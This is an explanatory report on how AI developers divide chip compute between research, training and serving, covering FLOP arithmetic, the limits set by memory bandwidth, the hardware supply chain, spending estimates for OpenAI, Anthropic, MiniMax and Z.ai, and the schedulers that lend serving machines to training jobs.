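# How AI training and inference share compute, and the supply chain risks in AI hardware

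## What training and serving demand of hardware, and who makes it

AI chips are processors that do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers of large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, use hundreds of thousands of these chips for training and inference. Training is the computation that creates a model and makes later corrections to it. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model to produce output, and it is usually called serving when the output goes to users. Most AI chips can do both, so a developer can switch them between the two at short notice. Getting more chips takes much longer because production depends on a small number of companies, and at some steps on only one.

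### Training, and how to count it

A language model is a long series of calculations on text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

Training repeats one cycle. The chips run a batch of text through the model to predict each next token, then compare the predictions with the actual tokens. They then work backward through the model to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. Developers do this first on an enormous body of general text (pretraining), then on selected examples or the model's own scored answers (post-training).

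The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the chips have to trace the error both to the weights and to the intermediate results. That makes 6 FLOP per weight per token in training. Inference needs only the forward pass. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the two standard approximations are:

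- training compute ≈ 6ND FLOP
- inference compute ≈ 2N FLOP per token

N counts only active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which divide much of the network into separate blocks and send each token through only a few of them. Both formulas leave out most of the computation for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text, so the formulas underestimate the compute needed for very long documents.

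Training a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 20 trillion tokens. Serving it takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so serving has used as much compute as training after 60 trillion tokens, three times the number in the training data. A product with a billion users and 1,000 tokens per user per day would reach that total in two months.

Converting FLOP into chip time requires a chip and a utilization, the share of the chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip with a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. At an assumed utilization of 40%, the example run takes about 4.2 million H100-hours, or about 18 days on 10,000 chips. Using 16-bit arithmetic would roughly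 halve the peak speed and so roughly double the hours. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic effectively paid around $1.95 for an hour of H100-level computing in 2024. At that price, the 8-bit run would cost about $8 million, excluding the experiments that lead up to the final training run.

### Why generating text depends on memory

Inference has two phases, which strain the hardware differently. In prefill, the chips process the user's prompt. All of its tokens are available from the start, so the chips can fetch each weight from memory once and apply it to every token. In decode, the chips produce the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to run the model and fetch the weights again for each one. They also have to fetch the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier text to avoid recomputing them.

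Suppose that all the example model's parameters are active and that each takes up one byte. The weights then total 100 gigabytes, which is more than one H100 can hold but fits on two. The memory beside the processor is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, by the Google researchers Ma and Patterson (2026), lists five stacks for an H100, each delivering at most 819 gigabytes a second. The two chips together therefore need at least about 12 milliseconds to read the weights, while the arithmetic for one token would take them 0.05 milliseconds at peak speed. With a single user, the arithmetic units are busy less than half a percent of the time, and the user gets at most about 80 tokens a second, however fast those units are.

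Serving companies avoid some of this by batching, which means decoding answers for many users together so that one reading of the weights yields one token for each user. In the example, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights at around 240 users. Simulations in *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, also suggest that arithmetic becomes a limit at large batch sizes. At a batch of 256, its decode chips, which can do less arithmetic per second, were slower than simulated H100s.

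Batching doesn't help with the key-value cache, though, because each user has a different one. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory speed limits the attention part of decode at any batch size, and that with long texts the cache can take up as much memory as the weights or more. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that for Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, decode needs roughly 100 times as much data per FLOP as prefill.

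Newer chips have widened the gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory speed rose 17-fold.

The same number of FLOP can therefore take different amounts of chip time. If decode ran at only 10% utilization, the 60 trillion tokens in the example would take about 17 million H100-hours, four times as many as the training run with the same FLOP count.

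### What each workload needs

| | Training | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Usually the limit | Usually the limit | Light for the amount of data it moves |
| Memory | Large: weights, corrections to them and running statistics | Weights, plus a cache for the prompt | Weights and cache, in full, for every token |
| Network | High capacity among thousands of chips | Fast links among the chips that hold one copy of the model | Very short delays, for many small messages |
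| Time | Weeks or months per run | Seconds or less before the answer begins | A steady stream of tokens |

Training needs much more memory than serving, which the memory row doesn't show. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes for the example model, while serving the model needs 100 gigabytes.

The work in all three columns is largely the same operation, multiplying large grids of numbers. A chip with fast arithmetic, memory and links is therefore useful for all of them, and data centers use both Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) for training and serving. Moving hardware from training to serving is easier than the reverse. An operator can split a training cluster into many independent copies of a model and serve users from each, but small groups of serving machines in scattered locations lack the network to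 train one large model together.

An older chip that is no longer economical for frontier training can still serve users. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it, and chips often stay in wide use after that.

More specialized hardware is starting to appear. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, reported in September 2025, which runs prefill and decode on different sets of GPUs. OpenAI has since published the first benchmark results for its Jalapeño inference chip. As such chips make up more of a developer's fleet, the developer can probably switch less of it to training.

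### The supply chain, step by step

1. Lithography machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. One of them weighs about 165 tons.
2. Chip design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most AI chips, and Huawei designs the leading Chinese ones. Designing an advanced chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and some companies get help: Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs and works on custom chips for OpenAI and Meta.
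3. Fabrication. TSMC, in Taiwan, turns nearly all of these designs into silicon, on wafers about 30 centimeters across. Huawei has had to rely on a separate manufacturing chain since US export controls cut back its access to TSMC.
4. High-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM. By the end of 2025 memory accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading US designers' AI chips, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found.
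5. Advanced packaging. TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Its name for the process is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and ordinary packaging cannot fit in enough connections.
6. Servers. Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro combine the chips with ordinary processors, network equipment, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia's current systems link 72 GPUs in one rack.
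7. Data centers. Large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft build most of the sites, alongside specialists such as CoreWeave. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and packaging and memory have both limited it since 2024. Competition among chip designers also protects against supply problems less than it might seem. A developer who cannot get Nvidia's chips may be able to rent Google's or Amazon's, but TSMC makes those too, and TSMC and the memory makers all depend on specialized equipment from companies like ASML.

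### Who uses the world's AI compute

Chip counts are of little use when one chip can do several times the work of another, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100 and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

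The measure covers peak arithmetic and ignores memory, so it is a better guide to training than to serving. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that worldwide capacity to serve AI agents, models that work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, based on a calculation that included memory and the links between chips. Plain 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

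Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from September, has the most recent estimates for the five developers thought to have the most compute. They cover research, training and inference together, as of December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
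| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips based on the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. For Google and Meta, it is hard to separate the AI laboratory's chips from those the rest of the company needs for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

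The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but not all of them were running. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running and the five developers had 38% of them. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were running and the five had 51%. Epoch AI concluded in May, before it published the estimates in the table, that the five probably had less than half. That still seems more likely than not, but it depends on a delay that nobody has measured well.

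The rest went to smaller developers, companies that run openly available models, and AI other than language models, such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of the compute they used. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

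No equally complete count exists for 2026, and the shares have probably changed. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's estimated fleet nine months earlier. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

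A developer's compute cannot grow faster than the world's total indefinitely. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Within five years they hold about 80%. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the supply chain. To keep quadrupling it, they would need the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

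## How four companies divide compute between research, training and serving

There is enough public information to estimate how four AI developers divide their compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. All four have spent more on research compute than on serving. Research compute covers all model development, including experiments, synthetic data (training text that another model generates), unreleased models, and the final training runs for released models. Estimates for three of the companies put the final runs at between a tenth and a quarter of research compute.

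All of these figures are amounts of money. None of the four companies has published a measured split of its chips' time between research, training and serving over a whole year. The evidence ranges from stock-exchange filings to press reports of projections.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference | Inference as a share of the two | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Documents for investors, partly projections |
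| OpenAI, 2025 | $9–13 billion | $8.8 billion | 40–49% | Press reports and an earlier projection |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Press reports of near-final figures |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third of it | Under 33% | Total from its prospectus, split estimated |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Listing documents |
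| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Listing documents |

### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents that it shared with investors that September and that journalists later saw, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". Amortization spreads a cost over several years, so OpenAI spent more than $1 billion on that item. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, counted $2 billion, and added it to the $3 billion for training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. If the period was four years, training and research together come to $7 billion, and inference falls from 26% of the total to 20%.

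The $1.8 billion probably leaves out much of the use of OpenAI's models, because Microsoft licenses them for its own products, such as Copilot, and pays for that inference itself. As a check, Epoch AI compared the figure with OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion, which implies a plausible margin of about 50%. A later press report put inference and hosting together at $2.4 billion for the same year.

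*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates OpenAI's 2025 inference spending from its revenue. OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion and reportedly kept 33% of it after paying for inference, so it spent about $8.8 billion running its models. Between 40% and 50% of that spending went to people who use ChatGPT for free. Serving therefore includes a large expense that brings in little revenue directly and that a company could plausibly record as marketing.

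OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2025 is less certain. Sevilla and colleagues put inference at 40% of OpenAI's compute, which would make research compute about $13 billion. A projection from The Information, which Epoch AI used in September 2025, was only $9 billion, which would make research and inference almost equal. The journalist Ed Zitron has since made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, costs came to $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Either estimate could fit within those totals.

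Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, but there is no breakdown of that total between research, training and serving. By all of these estimates, inference took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024. It isn't known whether that share kept growing in 2026.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's 2025 figures also come from The Information, which reported in December 2025 that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training its models and expected a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI counted all of the $4.1 billion as research compute. A 40% margin means the product's direct costs were 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI counted all of that as inference. Some of it may have paid for other things, such as customer support.

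Anthropic's own accounts support the total. The research firm Sacra puts the company's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.381 billion. If the full-year total was $6.8 billion, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is consistent with the roughly $3.4 billion it spent in the next quarter. These figures don't show how Anthropic divided the money.

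Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, combines research and serving in one expense called "compute and infrastructure". The filing reports $8.945 billion for this expense in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The split between research and serving is less certain than these figures. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the money went to research and development and that, by one estimate, less than a third went to serving customers.

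A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* lists an 85% margin among the filing's headline figures. If that margin is the share of first-half revenue left after serving costs, serving cost 15% of $16.286 billion, or $2.4 billion, which is 27% of the compute bill.

It would also mean that serving cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents in the estimate for 2025. A fourfold drop in about a year suggests that the two margins include different costs, for example because they treat free users differently, although more efficient software and higher-priced products could explain part of it. The apparent decline in Anthropic's inference share, from 40% to under a third, may therefore not be real.

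Anthropic added third-quarter figures when it amended its prospectus in November. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion that quarter, more than in the whole first half, and Sacra puts the nine-month total at $18.808 billion. The company had spent $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Revenue also rose, to $17 billion, but compute rose from 48% to 58% of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

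The 58% includes research, so it is not the cost of serving alone. It is also a poor measure of how much computing Anthropic did, because about $5 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts for comparable capacity. Spending rose by roughly 77% from the second quarter to the third, but the number of chip-hours probably rose by less.

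Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes that developers report how they allocate compute. The company estimated that during July 13–20, 2026, safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute and research carried out by AI systems used about 12%, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. Both figures are shares of research compute, so they don't show how Anthropic divides compute between research and serving.

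*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a format for fuller disclosure. A company would log every job and sort its chip-hours into serving customers, checking for misuse, research that makes models more capable, other research, and idle time. Internal inference, such as running coding agents for the company's own staff, would count as one of the two kinds of research, depending on its purpose. The paper's example percentages are invented, and no company has yet published real ones in this form.

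### Final training runs and the price of a FLOP

The share that goes to final training runs has to be estimated separately, because companies don't report it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared MiniMax and Z.ai with OpenAI after the two Chinese companies listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. They took research spending from the listing documents, estimated the FLOP behind each released model, and converted the FLOP into dollars:

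cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The division gives chip-hours, as before (3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour), and multiplying those by the rental price gives the cost. For most models, Denain and Wu used the 16-bit peak speed of Nvidia's H800 (989 trillion operations a second), a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining, and a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour.

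At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the previous section's example run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs 13.5 million chip-hours and costs $27 million. The cost is $14 million at the favorable ends of the utilization and price ranges, and $67 million at the unfavorable ends. The earlier estimate was about $8 million because it assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization. The cost of a run can therefore vary several-fold for the same FLOP count.

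Denain and Wu dealt with this by running 50,000 simulations with different values for utilization, price and any missing FLOP counts. Each simulation applied the same utilization and price to all models. If the true price was higher than they assumed, it was higher for every model, so the errors don't cancel when the costs are added.

| | Research compute | Share in final training runs | Implied cost of final runs |
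|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The largest item at OpenAI was GPT-4.5, a very large model released in early 2025. Epoch AI based its estimate for this model on the hardware used instead of a FLOP count, because the evidence on the hardware was better. It estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. Sixty thousand chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $350 million, most of the $480 million total. The evidence for some other models was much thinner. Epoch AI assumed that training the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, took 1% to 30% of the compute used to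 train the models they were built on.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo family of video models. Without Hailuo, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because it excludes Hailuo's training runs from the numerator but keeps the research behind them in the denominator. Epoch AI's pages also differ on dates. One gives MiniMax's research compute as $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, and another gives it as $142 million for the last nine of those months. Unless MiniMax spent almost nothing in late 2024, one of these is wrong. If the twelve-month figure is too low, the 22.6% share is too high.

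Z.ai's figure covers only fees paid to outside compute providers. Z.ai also owns some hardware, so its true research spending was higher and the share that went to final runs was lower.

Timing also matters more for Z.ai. Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with models released one quarter later, to allow for the delay before release. Z.ai spent $183 million of the $216 million in the second half of the period, more than five times as much as in the first, so shifting the window by a few months can change the result considerably.

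The assumptions about reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model learns from its own scored attempts, are also uncertain. The article's main text gives a utilization of 5–20% for this work, but the appendix gives 1–10%. At the lower range, the same number of FLOP would cost two to five times as much, which would raise the share that goes to final runs for models that use a lot of reinforcement learning.

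Even a perfect estimate of how spending is divided would not show how FLOP are divided, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Jobs fail, researchers stop to fix errors, and machines wait between tests. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 30% utilization and the rest of its research 15%, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but almost 18% of the FLOP. They would still be a minority, but the difference matters when inferring a company's total research compute from the size of its published models.

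A low share for final runs also means that most of a model's cost goes to finding out how to train it. A company behind the frontier can learn some of this from publications, rumors or training on a better model's output, and should be able to put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax might fit this pattern. Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion from three companies with such wide error ranges.

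### Why industry forecasts put inference first

Industry forecasts seem to contradict these accounts. The consulting firm Deloitte, for example, forecast that inference would make up about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, but inference made up less than half of compute at the developers in the table above.

The forecast and the accounts differ partly because the forecast covers all of the world's AI chips, while the accounts cover a few companies. The five largest developers probably had between 38% and 51% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's first guess in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* is that only about half of that goes to their frontier laboratories. Many companies other than the large developers only run models that someone else trained.

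This can reconcile the numbers only if everyone else does very little training. Suppose the five developers have 45% of the world's compute and use 35% of it for inference. For inference to reach two-thirds of the world's compute, everyone else would have to use 93% of their compute for it. If the developers have 38% of the compute and use 40% of it for inference, everyone else would still have to use 83%. That seems high, since recommendation systems need frequent retraining and cloud customers train their own models.

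The two sides may also define inference differently. Developers sort compute by purpose in their accounts, so when a model generates practice answers for its own training, they count that as research. Someone who sorts by type of computation would call the same work inference, along with generating synthetic data, running internal coding agents and many evaluations. If 30% of research compute is inference in this broader sense (an assumption for illustration), the developers' inference share in the first example rises from 35% to about 55%, and the rest of the world needs an inference share of only 77% to bring the average to two-thirds.

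Deloitte's figure is therefore compatible with the accounts, especially under the broader definition, but they don't confirm it. The figure is a forecast, and nobody has published a comparable split for Google or Meta, which own far more chips than MiniMax or Z.ai ever rented.

### How expected use affects the size of a model

Research as a whole costs more than serving, but final training runs can cost much less than serving. In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on inference as on final training runs. A developer that expects heavy use has a reason to make its model cheaper to run, even if this makes training more expensive.

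The formulas from the previous section express the choice. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and T tokens of expected use over its lifetime, the total is:

total compute ≈ 6ND + 2NT FLOP

Prompts and answers both count toward T. The developer wants to minimize total compute for a given quality. A smaller N reduces both terms, but a smaller model needs more training data (a larger D) to reach the same quality.

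How much it has to rise is an empirical question. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of several hundred training runs. It predicts a model's loss, the average error in predicting the next token, from its size and its training data. With the constants at slightly higher precision than usual, it is:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.336 + 410.7 / D^0.283

The first term is error that no model can remove. The second shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows, so a developer can make up for a smaller model by training it on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to find the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, and ignored what happened after training.

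Sardana and colleagues added the cost of use in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2023), named after the DeepMind model Chinchilla. One of their examples compares models with 13 billion and 7 billion parameters that have the same predicted loss and each handle 2 trillion tokens of use:

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.58 trillion | 1.24 trillion |
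| Training compute (6ND) | 4.5 × 10²² FLOP | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Inference compute (2NT) | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Total | 9.7 × 10²² FLOP | 8.0 × 10²² FLOP |

The larger model takes the least compute to train to this quality. The smaller one needs more than twice as much data and 16% more training compute, but it saves more than that in use, so total compute falls by 17%. However, a model with 3 billion parameters would need 8.7 trillion training tokens to reach the same loss, and its total compute would be more than double that of the 7-billion-parameter model.

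The best size follows from a short derivation. Minimizing 6ND + 2NT while keeping the loss constant gives the condition:

(0.336 × 406.4 / N^0.336) ÷ (0.283 × 410.7 / D^0.283) = 1 + T / 3D

The numerator of the fraction on the left measures how much the loss would fall if the model were a small percentage larger, and the denominator measures how much it would fall with the same percentage increase in data. If no use is expected, T is zero and the two should be equal. As T grows, the developer should stop adding parameters earlier, while a larger model would still reduce the loss more than the same percentage increase in data. T / 3D is inference compute divided by training compute. In the example it is about 0.54, and the 7-billion-parameter model almost exactly satisfies the condition.

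The case for small models is stronger in dollars than in FLOPs, because generating text usually achieves lower utilization than training, so each FLOP of inference costs more. Sardana and colleagues therefore repeated their calculation in dollars. They also trained 47 models to test whether the formula holds when a small model uses far more training data than usual, and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter model in the example uses about 180 tokens per parameter.

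These papers describe models that answered straight away, so the number of tokens per answer was roughly fixed. In *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI studied ways to vary the amount of compute used per answer, such as generating many answers and choosing the best. They found that developers could often cut training compute by about 90% without losing performance if they used at least ten times as much compute on each answer.

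Reasoning models made this kind of exchange routine from late 2024. They generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, and the answers tend to improve with its length. T therefore depends partly on how long the developer decides this text should be, as well as on how much people are expected to use the model. The larger T is, the more reason the developer has to keep N small.

Before new post-training methods appeared, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, developers could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.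 The saving varies with the task, and the estimate relies on limited data. The formula for loss doesn't account for this improvement because it covers only pretraining.

Epoch AI thinks this is why OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5. Lower serving costs may have been another reason to choose a smaller model, but how much they mattered is unclear. OpenAI was also short of time, and post-training a larger model would have needed more experiments and data. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that within about a year it would no longer be a small part of the total. Further increases would then require larger training runs again.

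Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even on the lower projection.

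## DeepSeek's fleet: moving machines between serving and training

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the open models V3 and R1, moves machines between serving and training every day. According to *Day 6*, its technical overview from early 2025, the company serves its models on all its nodes (servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each) at peak times during the day. At night, when fewer people use the models, it serves them on fewer nodes and uses the rest for research and training.

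The overview includes figures for the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. Serving took up 278 nodes at its peak, or 2,224 chips, and 226.75 nodes on average. If every node that serving didn't need went to other work, the gap between peak and average freed:

(278 − 226.75) × 8 × 24 = 9,840 GPU-hours a day

The freed 9,840 GPU-hours are 18% of what 278 nodes can deliver in a day. They are worth about $20,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price in DeepSeek's own cost estimate. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s (Srivathsun, *DeepSeek Open Infra*, 2025), so the freed hours equal almost five hours a day on a cluster of that size. That is useful for experiments but small compared with what a frontier model needs. At this rate, the example run from the first section, at 4.2 million H100-hours, would take about 14 months. The true number of freed hours is probably somewhat lower because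 switching takes time. Demand on other days may also have followed a different pattern.

The average also doesn't show how many chips are free at once. If serving stayed at its peak for 12 hours and at a constant lower level for the other 12, that lower level would be 175.5 nodes, leaving 820 chips free during those hours. A shorter, deeper dip would free more chips for less time.

DeepSeek's setup makes it fairly easy to move machines between serving and training. It serves on the same kind of chip that it trained V3 on, and it decodes in groups of 18 nodes, so shutting down one group frees 144 chips at once. But the company charges less at night, which moves some demand into the quiet hours and leaves fewer chips free for training.

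### How a scheduler lends a machine

Capacity lending means giving idle serving machines to training or batch work and taking them back when users return. Taking them back usually requires preemption, which is interrupting a running job so that a more urgent one can use its chips. DeepSeek doesn't explain how its software does this, but two other Chinese companies have described their systems in detail. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Lyra*, used data from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, describe a system from the financial technology company Ant Group. Together they give times for most of the steps:

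1. Forecast demand. Lyra uses a small neural network to predict how many serving machines users will need over the next five minutes. It never lends the last 2% of the serving cluster, because the median surge within five minutes is about that large. ModelLess makes no forecast and treats a model as idle after a fixed time without a request, such as 30 or 60 seconds.
2. Drain requests. The scheduler sends no new requests to the machine and lets it finish the ones it has, which takes as long as the longest answer. DeepSeek's service produces 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, so an answer of 5,000 tokens takes about four minutes.
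3. Unload the model. ModelLess clears the chips' memory in about one second and keeps a copy of the weights in the server's ordinary memory. This is the time for GLM-5.2, a model of 373 gigabytes spread over eight chips. The first unloading takes 80 to 108 seconds because the system has to make the copy.
4. Start or enlarge a training job. A waiting job can start on the machine, or a running job can add workers, which are copies of the training program that process more data in parallel. Lyra's calculation of which job gets how many chips took at most 0.02 seconds. Loading the job takes longer and depends on its size.
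5. Save the job's state. Before the machine goes back, the job writes a checkpoint, a file with the weights and the running statistics it needs to continue. For the 100-billion-parameter example model, this is up to 1.6 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to write at an assumed 100 gigabytes a second.
6. Preempt the job. It stops and goes back into the queue. In Lyra's tests on real machines, this happened to about 9% of jobs and cost them 63 seconds on average.
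7. Reload the model. GLM-5.2 needs 2.9 to 4.4 seconds to return from the server's ordinary memory. A cold start, which loads the model from disk and prepares it from scratch, takes 244 to 277 seconds.

Good traffic forecasts save GPU time even when no machines are lent to training. *SageServe* (2025) proposes a system that uses them to decide how many copies of a model to run in each region. On a week of real traffic with over 10 million requests, it needed 25% fewer GPU-hours.

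Training tolerates these interruptions better than serving because no user is waiting for a response. The large jobs that could change size at ByteDance ran for 14.2 hours on average, so a 63-second interruption lengthens the average job by about 0.1%. The same delay is unacceptable when serving users. For example, Ant Group's stricter target for its online models is a median wait of less than two seconds for the first token with short prompts.

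This assumes that the job saves its state. Many of ByteDance's jobs made no checkpoints, so they had to start again from the beginning if interrupted. When Lyra has to return machines, it begins with those that hold only the optional extra workers of larger jobs, since those jobs can continue without them. It then chooses machines in an order meant to stop as few jobs as possible. Each machine's score is the sum, over the jobs on it, of one divided by the number of machines the job uses, so a job on two machines adds one half to the score of each. Lyra takes the machine with the lowest score, then recalculates the scores without the jobs this stopped, since taking their other machines does them no further harm.

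### Lending servers, sharing chips and pooling models

Lyra lends whole servers, usually for hours. Newer systems move capacity in smaller units or for shorter periods. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese internet company Tencent that runs urgent and deferrable inference on the same chip. ModelLess lends groups of chips, and each handover takes seconds. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba's system for serving many models from a shared pool of GPUs.

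| System | Test setting | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra (Li and colleagues) | Simulation of 15 days at ByteDance, with 3,544 training GPUs and 4,160 serving GPUs | Jobs start in order of arrival, without lending | Average wait before a job starts falls from 51 to 34 minutes; GPUs in use rise from 52% to 65% |
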